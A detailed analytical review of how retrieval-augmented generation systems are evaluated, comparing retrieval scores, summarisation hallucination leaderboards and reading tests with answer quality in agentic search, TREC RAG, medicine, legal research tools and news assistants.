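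Computing this kind of recall requires running the agent first, so it saves little computation compared with testing the whole system. Recall can also be high when accuracy is low. In a trial with GPT-5.2, recall was 74.7% and accuracy was 45.1%. The agent hit a limit of 100 steps on 354 questions, which counted as wrong, and got about 79% of the questions it finished right.

### Evidence found but not read

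Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave agents a well-configured BM25 that retrieved up to 1,000 pages per search. The agents saw excerpts from the first five and could browse further down the list or open a page. GPT-5 reached 74.6% accuracy with 11 searches per question. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. Under the same judge, the earlier GPT-5 agents scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, each with more than 20 searches per question.

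The comparison changes several things at once, including the settings, the number of pages retrieved, the reading tools and the time limit. Hsu and colleagues also didn't run an embedding model inside the new system, where it might have done even better. Tuning the BM25 settings alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, so retrieval quality still mattered a great deal even with a strong agent.

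They also recorded how much of the evidence reached each stage of the process. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the evidence pages, the agent saw excerpts from 73.6%, and it opened or cited 58.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5's searches returned 94.1% of the evidence, but its accuracy was only 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate (69.8%), although its searches returned less of the evidence (81.2%).

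Across the nine models that Hsu and colleagues tested, accuracy has a correlation of 0.00 with the share of evidence returned, 0.45 with the share seen in excerpts, and 0.51 with the share opened or cited. Nine models are too few for precise figures, but the zero correlation makes sense. When a search returns 1,000 pages, nearly every model's searches include the evidence, so the differences in accuracy come from what the models do with the results.

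### The retriever against the writer

In TREC's RAG tracks, systems write cited reports rather than return short facts. The 2025 overview lists retrieval scores and answer scores separately and doesn't correlate them. In one of its tasks, however, the organisers gave every team the same ranked lists to base answers on. Strict vital scores for the 25 submissions, graded by GPT-4.1, ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. Retrieval scores could not have predicted any of this variation, because they were the same for every team.

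A group from Johns Hopkins entered four retrieval runs, with nDCG@30 from 0.54 to 0.66, and four answer runs with matching names, which scored between 0.27 and 0.29. If each answer run used the retrieval run with the matching name, as the names suggest, a sizeable difference in retrieval quality made almost no difference to the answer scores.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for two agents that differed mainly in retrieval. One had separate keyword and embedding searches, and the other had a single search that merged the two rankings. The merged search needed 14% fewer queries. On one set of 17 requests, it covered 90.9% of the required items, compared with 86.2% for the separate searches. On another set of 25, it covered 72.3%, compared with 72.1%. Neither difference in coverage was statistically significant. The model that wrote the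 report had a much larger effect. In the team's own tests on 15 requests, merging the searches raised an automatic quality grade by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 3, while replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-OSS 120B as the writer lowered it by 1.07.

Agents that edit software show the same pattern. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) measures how often an agent changes exactly the right files. Over 96 tasks with the same language model, this rate differed by no more than about 4 percentage points among four search tools. On 30 of those tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% across four set-ups that used three different language models between them.

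Coverage is also an incomplete measure of a good report. Zendel and colleagues entered two systems whose reports human assessors compared side by side. On the set of 17 requests, the system built on the open-weight model GLM-5 covered 82.1% of the items and one built on GPT-5.6 Sol covered 88.7%, yet the assessors preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of the 17. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, though neither quality explained which requests it did best on. On the 25 other requests, where the assessors wrote nuggets before comparing, they preferred the GPT-5.6 Sol system, but that difference could be due to chance. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a third of the required items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the other report covered 83% and won six.

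## Whether summarisation and reading tests rank models as retrieval-augmented tasks do

In systems that write reports, changing the language model often affects quality more than changing the retriever. A builder choosing a model therefore wants a test that is easy to run and ranks models by the quality of their RAG answers. Summarisation tests are popular because they need neither a retriever nor reference answers.

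### A credit score for language models

In 2023, Vectara's *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems* announced an open-source checker and a scorecard of how often eleven language models hallucinated in summaries. The company compared the scorecard to "a FICO score for hallucinations in RAG systems", referring to the credit score American lenders use to judge whether a borrower will repay.

Summarisation and retrieval-augmented generation have a lot in common. In both, the generator restates part of a supplied text in fewer words and should add nothing of its own. A model that invents details when summarising a page about Carer's Allowance will probably also invent some when answering a question from that page.

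But a summariser doesn't have to choose among passages. The carer's chatbot may receive the current page, the old guide with the £151 limit and the State Pension rule together, and must select the one that answers her question. It may also have to detect that two passages contradict each other, or decline to answer if none is sufficient. A summary can also score perfectly while leaving out the one fact she needs. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all hallucinations by copying the article.

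To check whether summary scores predict RAG quality, one would need to compare models' scores with the quality of their answers in working RAG systems. The 2023 announcement contains no such comparison. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for Vectara's checker that links its score to a model's reliability under varying retrieval quality, even though the summarisation test involves no retrieval.

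Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells RAG software, and when it published the scorecard, it was using the two top-ranked models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to write its customers' answers. That doesn't show that the scores were biased, and anyone could download the checker and repeat the original test. Outsiders can't fully repeat the newer version because it uses a commercial checker and unpublished articles.

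### From short news articles to long manuals

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, with a median length of about 217 words. In the first results, GPT-4 hallucinated in 3.0% of its summaries, GPT-3.5 in 3.5%, Claude 2 in 8.5% and Google's PaLM Chat in 27.2%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is 0.5 points, or about five summaries, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The results were therefore enough to identify PaLM Chat as a poor choice, but not to separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5.

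As models improved, more of them bunched together at the top. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles:

| | Original leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Subjects | Mostly news and encyclopedia text | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Checker | Open version of HHEM | Commercial version of HHEM |

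Under the new prompt, the model must use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. If the model can't summarise the text, it should reply with a fixed sentence. HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the answer rate, and its launch chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. A model that answers 95% of the time and hallucinates in 5% of those summaries could still have a rate between 4.75% and 9.75% on all the articles, depending on how it would have handled the ones it refused.

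Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and did not rank in the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Rates generally rose with article length and were higher for complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device, than for simple ones.

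Longer summaries also fail more often, even at the same error rate per claim. If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 4.9% of the time, and one with thirty claims 14% of the time. Long articles allow long summaries, so some of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite could come from how much each model writes. For someone who wants short answers to questions about benefits, the error rate per claim might be more informative than the failure rate per summary.

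### Twelve models on four tasks

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, also tested models on tasks closer to RAG. They had 12 models summarise articles from FaithBench and RAGTruth, answer questions from supplied passages, and write overviews of businesses from structured data. FaithJudge, the checker that uses human annotations of the same source text, counted the responses with hallucinations (and the few that were invalid for other reasons):

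| Model | FaithBench summaries (of 72) | RAGTruth summaries (of 150) | Answers to questions (of 139) | Business overviews (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| o3-mini | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 |
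| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 13 | 6 | 33 |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31 | 15 | 14 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 20 | 13 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 |

The paper gives these counts but no correlations between the tasks. For Spearman's correlation, tied models share the average of their ranks, and the average rank is 6.5. With $R_i$ for a model's rank on RAGTruth summaries and $S_i$ for its rank on questions,

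$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(R_i-6.5)(S_i-6.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-6.5)^2\,\sum_i(S_i-6.5)^2}}=\frac{94}{\sqrt{140\times141}}=0.67.$$

The same calculation for the other pairs gives the table below. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which is only approximate for ranks.

| Tasks compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries and questions | 0.67 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| FaithBench summaries and questions | 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.81 |
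| FaithBench summaries and RAGTruth summaries | 0.29 | −0.34 to 0.74 |
| RAGTruth summaries and business overviews | 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.66 |
| FaithBench summaries and business overviews | 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| Questions and business overviews | 0.33 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

The model rankings from the two sets of summaries agree less with each other than either does with the ranking from question answering. If one summarisation test can't predict the results of another, a builder has little reason to trust either as a measure of how prone a model is to hallucinate in general.

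Much of this disagreement may be noise. On average, the models hallucinated in 15 of the 150 RAGTruth summaries. If every model had the same true rate of 10%, chance would give their counts a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{150\times0.1\times0.9}=3.7$. The actual standard deviation is 3.6, so these counts barely distinguish the models. Chance differences should be somewhat smaller than this formula gives, because the articles vary in difficulty and every model summarised the same ones. On questions, the standard deviation is 5.0, while chance would produce about 2.8.

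Adding the two summary counts reduces the noise. The combined count correlates at 0.79 with hallucinations in answers to questions (0.40 to 0.94) and at 0.62 with those in business overviews (0.08 to 0.88). These correlations are the best support for the proxy claim in these data, and they suggest that a larger and more varied set of summaries would predict hallucinations better than either set alone.

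These results depend a lot on the two Gemini models, which gave one hallucinated answer each. Without them, the correlation with questions falls to 0.64 for the combined summaries and from 0.44 to 0.03 for the FaithBench summaries.

The summaries would have worked well for a builder who only wants the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest hallucinations on FaithBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fewest on RAGTruth's summaries, and the two models tied for first place on questions. The summaries were worse at revealing serious weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B had the same FaithBench score as three other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hallucinated in more than half of its business overviews.

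General ability doesn't fully explain the order either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the 12 models, hallucinated less often overall than the much more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

All four tasks supply the text, so none of them tests retrieval.

### Rankings by checkers and by people

The choice of checker can also change how models rank. Tamber and colleagues compared three rankings of the ten models whose FaithBench summaries people had annotated. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the human annotators, and the older Vectara leaderboard, which uses HHEM, reversed 16. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to Kendall correlations with the human ranking of 0.73 and 0.29.

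Two random rankings of ten models would disagree on 22.5 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. The leaderboard's 16 disagreements are therefore only slightly fewer than expected by chance.

The comparison is unfair to HHEM, however. The leaderboard ranks models on a large set of mostly ordinary articles, while the human ranking comes from FaithBench's deliberately difficult ones, and the models' true order could differ between the two sets. FaithJudge had a large advantage because it was applied to the same articles the annotators used and was given some of their notes.

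The human ranking also changes depending on whether one counts only unwanted hallucinations or includes benign and questionable ones. A developer whose users would welcome correct background knowledge might choose a different model than a developer whose system must include only information its documents support.

Different judges agree better on the order of models than on how often they hallucinate. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses to all four tasks, 511 per model, using FaithJudge's method:

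| Model under test | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

One judge gives o3-mini a hallucination rate of 6% and another gives it 18%, so builders can't compare rates from leaderboards that use different judges. All three judges still rank Llama 4 Maverick last. The rankings show no clear sign of self-preference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second and Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself third.

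### Summaries among other long texts

Hallucination counts don't measure whether a response is complete or correct. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on seven kinds of task with long inputs, including summarisation and two versions of RAG, and graded the results against reference answers.

In the short-answer RAG task, each prompt contains the passage with the answer (HotpotQA questions need two passages) and many others that a retriever found for the same question but that don't contain the answer. The score is the share of responses that include the reference answer. In the second RAG task, models write long answers from retrieved passages and cite them, and the score combines correctness with citation quality. For summaries of novels and legal cases, GPT-4o checks how many of the reference summary's claims appear in the model's summary and how much of the model's summary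 the reference supports. Unlike Vectara's hallucination rate, this score rewards completeness.

The paper lists scores for 22 models with inputs of about 8,000 and 131,000 tokens, among other lengths. They give the following Spearman correlations:

| Tasks compared | 8,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation and short-answer RAG | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Summarisation and long answers with citations | 0.74 | 0.85 |
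| Short-answer RAG and long answers with citations | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Summary scores predict performance on both kinds of RAG fairly well. With the longest inputs, they predict cited answers better than the short-answer RAG scores do. Several models could find short answers in a long prompt but could barely produce usable cited answers. GPT-4, for example, scored 64.7 on short answers and 1.2 on cited ones. Yen and colleagues describe citation scores as correlating poorly with the other categories, which fits the correlation of 0.58 better than the one of 0.85.

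Claude 3.5 Sonnet considerably lowers the correlations with short-answer RAG. At the longest setting, it scored 94.7 on recalling facts from the prompt but 38.1 on short-answer RAG, which may reflect how it responded to the prompts rather than poor reading. Without Claude, the correlation between summarisation and short-answer RAG is 0.82 at 8,000 tokens and 0.83 at 131,000. The six other commercial models rank in the same order on both tasks at the longest setting. Among the 15 open-weight models, the correlation is 0.58.

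These results support summarisation as a predictor more than the hallucination counts do, but they don't validate Vectara's score. A model that copied one safe sentence would never hallucinate, but it would do badly in Yen and colleagues' test because it would leave out nearly everything. The models tested also range from weak open ones, some of which failed almost completely on long inputs, to the best commercial systems of 2024, and such a wide range raises correlations.

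Stronger models may do better at every task, and the raw correlations that Yen and colleagues report can't rule this out. Their benchmark has no separate test of general ability, but its scores for answering questions about whole books and film scripts are a rough substitute. At the longest setting and without Claude, controlling for those scores reduces the correlation between summarisation and short-answer RAG from 0.83 to 0.41. For long answers with citations, it falls from 0.82 to 0.47. With 21 models, the 95% intervals for both adjusted correlations run from about zero to about 0.75.

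This adjustment probably removes too much, because answering questions about a book uses some of the same reading skills as RAG. A test of mathematics or coding would be a better control. Still, someone building a RAG system who already knows how well the models answer questions about long documents may learn little more from their summary scores.

The "needle in a haystack" test, a simpler alternative to summarisation, hides one fact in unrelated text for the model to find. Yen and colleagues compared such artificial tests with more realistic tasks across 35 models, and no artificial test reached an average correlation above 0.8. They call these tests poor predictors, which seems harsh for correlations that may have been close to 0.8. A more practical problem with the original needle test is that most models score near 100% or near zero, so it can't rank the good ones. Versions with misleading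 needles separated the models better.

Yen and colleagues recommend the short-answer RAG tasks for quick checks during model development, because they predict performance on other realistic tasks better than the artificial tests do. They are also easy to grade, since a program only has to check whether the response contains the reference answer. A developer who can run these tasks has little reason to infer RAG performance from summary scores.

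*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) is a leaderboard for newer models that includes a summarisation task and two question-answering tasks with long inputs. Builders can therefore compare models on both kinds of task without assuming that results on one predict results on the other.

### Reading tests built for generators

The reading test by Itai and colleagues also measures whether models decline when they should. Its 54 answerable questions, each with at least eight passages in random order, cover four skills:

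- combining facts from several documents
- reasoning in several steps or doing arithmetic
- recognising that different wordings or categories match, such as earphones and "electronic devices"
- reading tables

In the other 60 cases, the evidence was missing, contradictory or cut off, and the right response was usually to decline.

GPT-5 did best overall on this reading test, with a score of 0.872 in both Japanese and English. But it hallucinated in more than 10% of its summaries on Vectara's new leaderboard, where many smaller models did better. One model's results aren't enough to conclude that the two tests disagree in general, and the reading test didn't include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the leader on summaries. Still, anyone who ruled out models with a summary hallucination rate above 10% would have ruled out GPT-5.

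Skill at answering and at declining to answer were nearly unrelated across the 15 models that Itai and colleagues tested. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was about 0.4 in Japanese and −0.03 in English. The Japanese figure has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be moderately strong.

The right choice of model then depends on the retriever. On the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.0% when it had the evidence and gave the right response to 88.3% of the other cases. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.0% and 96.7%. If the retriever finds sufficient passages for a share $s$ of questions, the expected shares of acceptable responses are

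$$0.870s+0.883(1-s)\quad\text{and}\quad0.650s+0.967(1-s).$$

The two models give acceptable responses equally often when retrieval succeeds 28% of the time ($s=0.28$). Gemini gives more above that rate, which any useful system should exceed. The break-even point could be higher if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal, as it would for the carer.

The benchmark is too small for fine comparisons. One answerable question is worth almost two percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5 (0.872) and Qwen3-235B, the best open-weight model (0.859), could easily be chance. Most of the unanswerable cases are answerable ones with the evidence removed, and only three contain contradictory documents. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the old and current benefit guides together.

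Google's FACTS benchmark comes closer to comparing a reading test with a full system, because it scores the same models on using a supplied document (grounding) and on answering with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists results for three models:

| Model | Grounding | Answering with search | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
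| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score almost the same on the grounding test, but Gemini leads by six points with search. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on both, so the grounding test does identify the weakest of the three. The memory test, which supplies no documents, ranks all three models in the same order as the search test. Gemini's lead with search may therefore come partly from memorised knowledge or greater general ability, rather than from better use of the pages it finds.

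## Expert evaluation and field evidence in medicine, law and news

Programs or language models graded most of the answers in the correlation studies. In medicine, law and news, where a wrong answer can harm someone's health or lose them a court case, specialists have read and graded the answers. In the medical study, they also graded the retrieved passages.

### From search to answer in medicine

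*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval, on 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The retrieval system, which the paper calls conventional RAG, searched PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia once, using the original question, and gave the top 16 passages to the model.

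The experts graded everything against "must-have statements", the points that an adequate answer has to include. Clinicians had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from experts' explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows graded the 800 responses without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The 18 experts made 80,482 judgements in total.

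A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have statement. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among their 16. On average, the passages for a question together supported 40.7% of its must-have statements.

Support fell further when the models chose what to cite. The passages GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the statements, and those Llama cited supported 22.1%. Over half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of most of those they looked up.

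In this study, factuality means correctness, judged against the expert answer or established medical knowledge, and completeness is nugget coverage. Retrieval lowered both:

| Measure | Change for GPT-4o | Change for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with no factual error | −6.0 points (68.0% to 62.0%) | −1.0 (39.5% to 38.5%) |
| Responses with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Share of statements that are factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
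| Share of must-have statements covered | −0.3 | −5.3 |

Conventional RAG reduced factuality by up to 6.0 points and completeness by up to 5.3, according to the paper's summary. The factuality figure is for whole responses by GPT-4o, while the completeness figure is for single statements in Llama's responses. A response contains about 20 statements on average, so a small rise in the error rate per statement can add errors to many responses.

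The six-point drop amounts to 12 responses out of 200. If the two sets of responses were independent, its standard error would be 4.8 points. Using the same questions in both sets should make the error somewhat smaller, but chance could still explain the drop. The experts also agreed only moderately on factuality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). The stronger evidence is that all eight changes are negative, although they come from the same 200 questions. The safest conclusion is that this kind of retrieval didn't help either model.

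### Which losses the passages caused

Kim and colleagues then checked whether statements were less likely to be factual when the cited passage was irrelevant. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%.

This is an association, and question difficulty could again explain some of it. But some individual cases look like cause and effect. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety.

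The evidence on completeness is better, because the experts graded the same must-have statements in the responses written without retrieval. Each cell gives the share covered without retrieval, then with it:

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

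Both models covered less of the information in the last row even without retrieval, so the retriever tended to miss facts that the models were also less likely to supply on their own. Comparing each row with its own score without retrieval removes most of that difference.

The first two rows are still not a fair comparison. A model is more likely to cite a passage when its answer includes a fact from that passage, so the first row contains facts that made it into the answer, and the second contains many that didn't. Some of the gain and some of the loss would appear even if citing had no effect.

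Retrieval happens before the model writes, so the answer can't affect whether the evidence was found. Averaging the first two rows, weighted by roughly how often each model cited the evidence it had, gives a gain of about 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama when the retriever found the evidence. When it didn't, the models lost 1.7 and 7.3 points, respectively. Passages that lacked a fact seem to have led the models, especially Llama, to leave out things they would otherwise have said.

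These figures also show that a retrieval coverage score is a poor guide to the finished answer. GPT-4o covered 56.4% of the must-have statements that no retrieved passage supported, presumably using knowledge from its training. If retrieving the evidence is what makes a model more likely to cover a statement, raising retrieval coverage by ten points would raise completeness by about 0.3 points for GPT-4o and one point for Llama.

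### Repairing the retrieval

Kim and colleagues next changed how passages are retrieved. In their enhanced RAG, the model first answers without passages, and its reasoning becomes the search query. A filter trained on the experts' relevance labels then removes passages it classifies as irrelevant. If none are left, the model answers without passages.

They tested nine models on 2,374 exam-style questions, and some of them on 1,278 published cases from the *JAMA* journals. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same model without retrieval:

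| Model | Exam questions, conventional | Exam questions, enhanced | *JAMA* cases, conventional | *JAMA* cases, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Conventional RAG searches with the original question, so every model received the same passages and would have had the same score on any retrieval metric. Yet the change in accuracy on the exam questions ranged from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 2.6, and six of the nine models became less accurate.

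Enhanced RAG beat conventional RAG for every model, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did better with no retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical collections contain, so extra passages add little and can cause errors. The tests also include little that a model could not have learned in training, such as a hospital's own protocols or a new guideline, and retrieval should matter more for such material.

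The models and questions stayed the same, so apart from random variation, the changes in retrieval must have caused the gains, and both parts contributed. This doesn't prove that more relevant passages caused the gains, because the filter also changes how many passages the model receives. GPT-5.4 may have recovered most of its loss partly because it received less text.

To see whether better passages and better answers went together, experts graded 45 of the *JAMA* cases with Llama 3.1 8B, and the passages for 27 of them:

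| Measure | No retrieval | Conventional | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages in the top eight | n/a | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Must-have statements in the top eight | n/a | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| Factual statements in the response | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Must-have statements in the response | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Correct final answers | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.1% |

All the scores improved, but much less in the responses than in the passages. Coverage rose by 7.5 points in the passages and by 1.2 in the responses. The 95% interval for the increase in the responses runs from −3.3 to 5.6, and the intervals for factuality and accuracy also include zero. The choice of answer score matters too. Compared with no retrieval, conventional RAG gave more correct final answers but fewer factual statements, though both differences are small.

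In the last test, the models listed likely diagnoses from 2,019 records of hospital dermatology consultations. In an automatic comparison, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a documented diagnosis first 10.5 points more often with enhanced RAG than without retrieval. Two dermatology residents then reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which system had produced each list, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements.

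| Result for 40 cases | No retrieval | Conventional | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis ranked first | 55.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the top three | 72.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the top five | 85.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Missed a severe or urgent diagnosis | 6 cases | 6 cases | 6 cases |

The ten-point gain over conventional RAG in the top three comes from four patients, and its interval runs from −2.5 to 25.0. Kim and colleagues treat this review as exploratory. The last row deserves more attention than an average score would give it, because it counts the cases with the most dangerous omission. Neither kind of retrieval reduced that number, although six cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

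### Real citations to cases that say something else

Lawyers need an answer and an authority that supports it. In 2023 and 2024, companies sold RAG as the way to get both. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the claims by putting 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts, recent changes in the law, mistaken premises and simple facts about cases. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. A second grader, working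 only from the written rules, agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 48.

An answer was accurate if it was correct and had valid legal support. It was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
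|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI was accurate three times as often. Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection and often gave no usable answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

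Many of the bad answers linked to real cases, so checking that each link opens a genuine court decision would not have caught them. Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge.

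A faithfulness check could catch the first of these, because the source contradicts the claim, but it might miss an error that comes from an outdated source. In a trial question outside the main test, Lexis+ AI based its answer on a real abortion case that had not been overturned. The case described a standard that the Supreme Court had since abandoned, so it misled much as the old benefit guide would. Magesh and colleagues count such an answer as badly grounded, even though it may follow its source closely.

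They also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents that each tool listed, and judged what had gone wrong. Multiplying the share of hallucinations with each cause by the tool's hallucination rate gives a rough share of all questions:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| A source that does not legally apply | 6% | 8% | 6% |
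| Faulty reasoning from the sources | 5% | 20% | 8% |

An answer can have more than one cause. The tools differ little in the first row, and Westlaw's high hallucination rate comes mainly from the third row. A score for retrieved documents would therefore probably not have reflected the main reason Westlaw did worse than Lexis+ AI. The table leaves out failed searches that ended in a refusal, so it understates Ask Practical Law AI's retrieval problems. The causes are also partly guesses, because the tools showed which documents they had retrieved but not which extracts the language model had read.

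All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. The comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary. Still, retrieval seems to have helped more here than in the medical study, perhaps because a general model retains less from training about individual court cases than about common diseases.

The vendors' response was partly about definitions. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said the company promised genuine linked citations, not perfection. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues published their first results. A Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases or statutes, which would exclude most of the errors above.

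The error rates are for products from early 2024, and the questions were deliberately hard, so a lawyer's everyday questions might produce fewer errors. Whatever the exact rates, a link can be genuine without supporting the answer.

### Sourcing and accuracy in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to 30 common news questions in 14 languages. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025.

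The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. The counts in the appendix give these rates of significant problems for each assistant:

| Assistant | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotes, where present | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.8% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Copilot | 15.4% | 18.4% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
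| ChatGPT | 23.6% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini | 71.6% | 13.9% | 20.3% | 12.6% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems and the fewest factual errors. The other three assistants rank in the same order on both measures, so the Kendall correlation across all four is zero. Four assistants are too few to estimate a correlation, but someone who picked an assistant for its sourcing could have passed over the one with the fewest factual errors. Gemini's advantage disappears when inaccurate quotes also count as errors, because all four assistants then have error rates between 18% and 22%.

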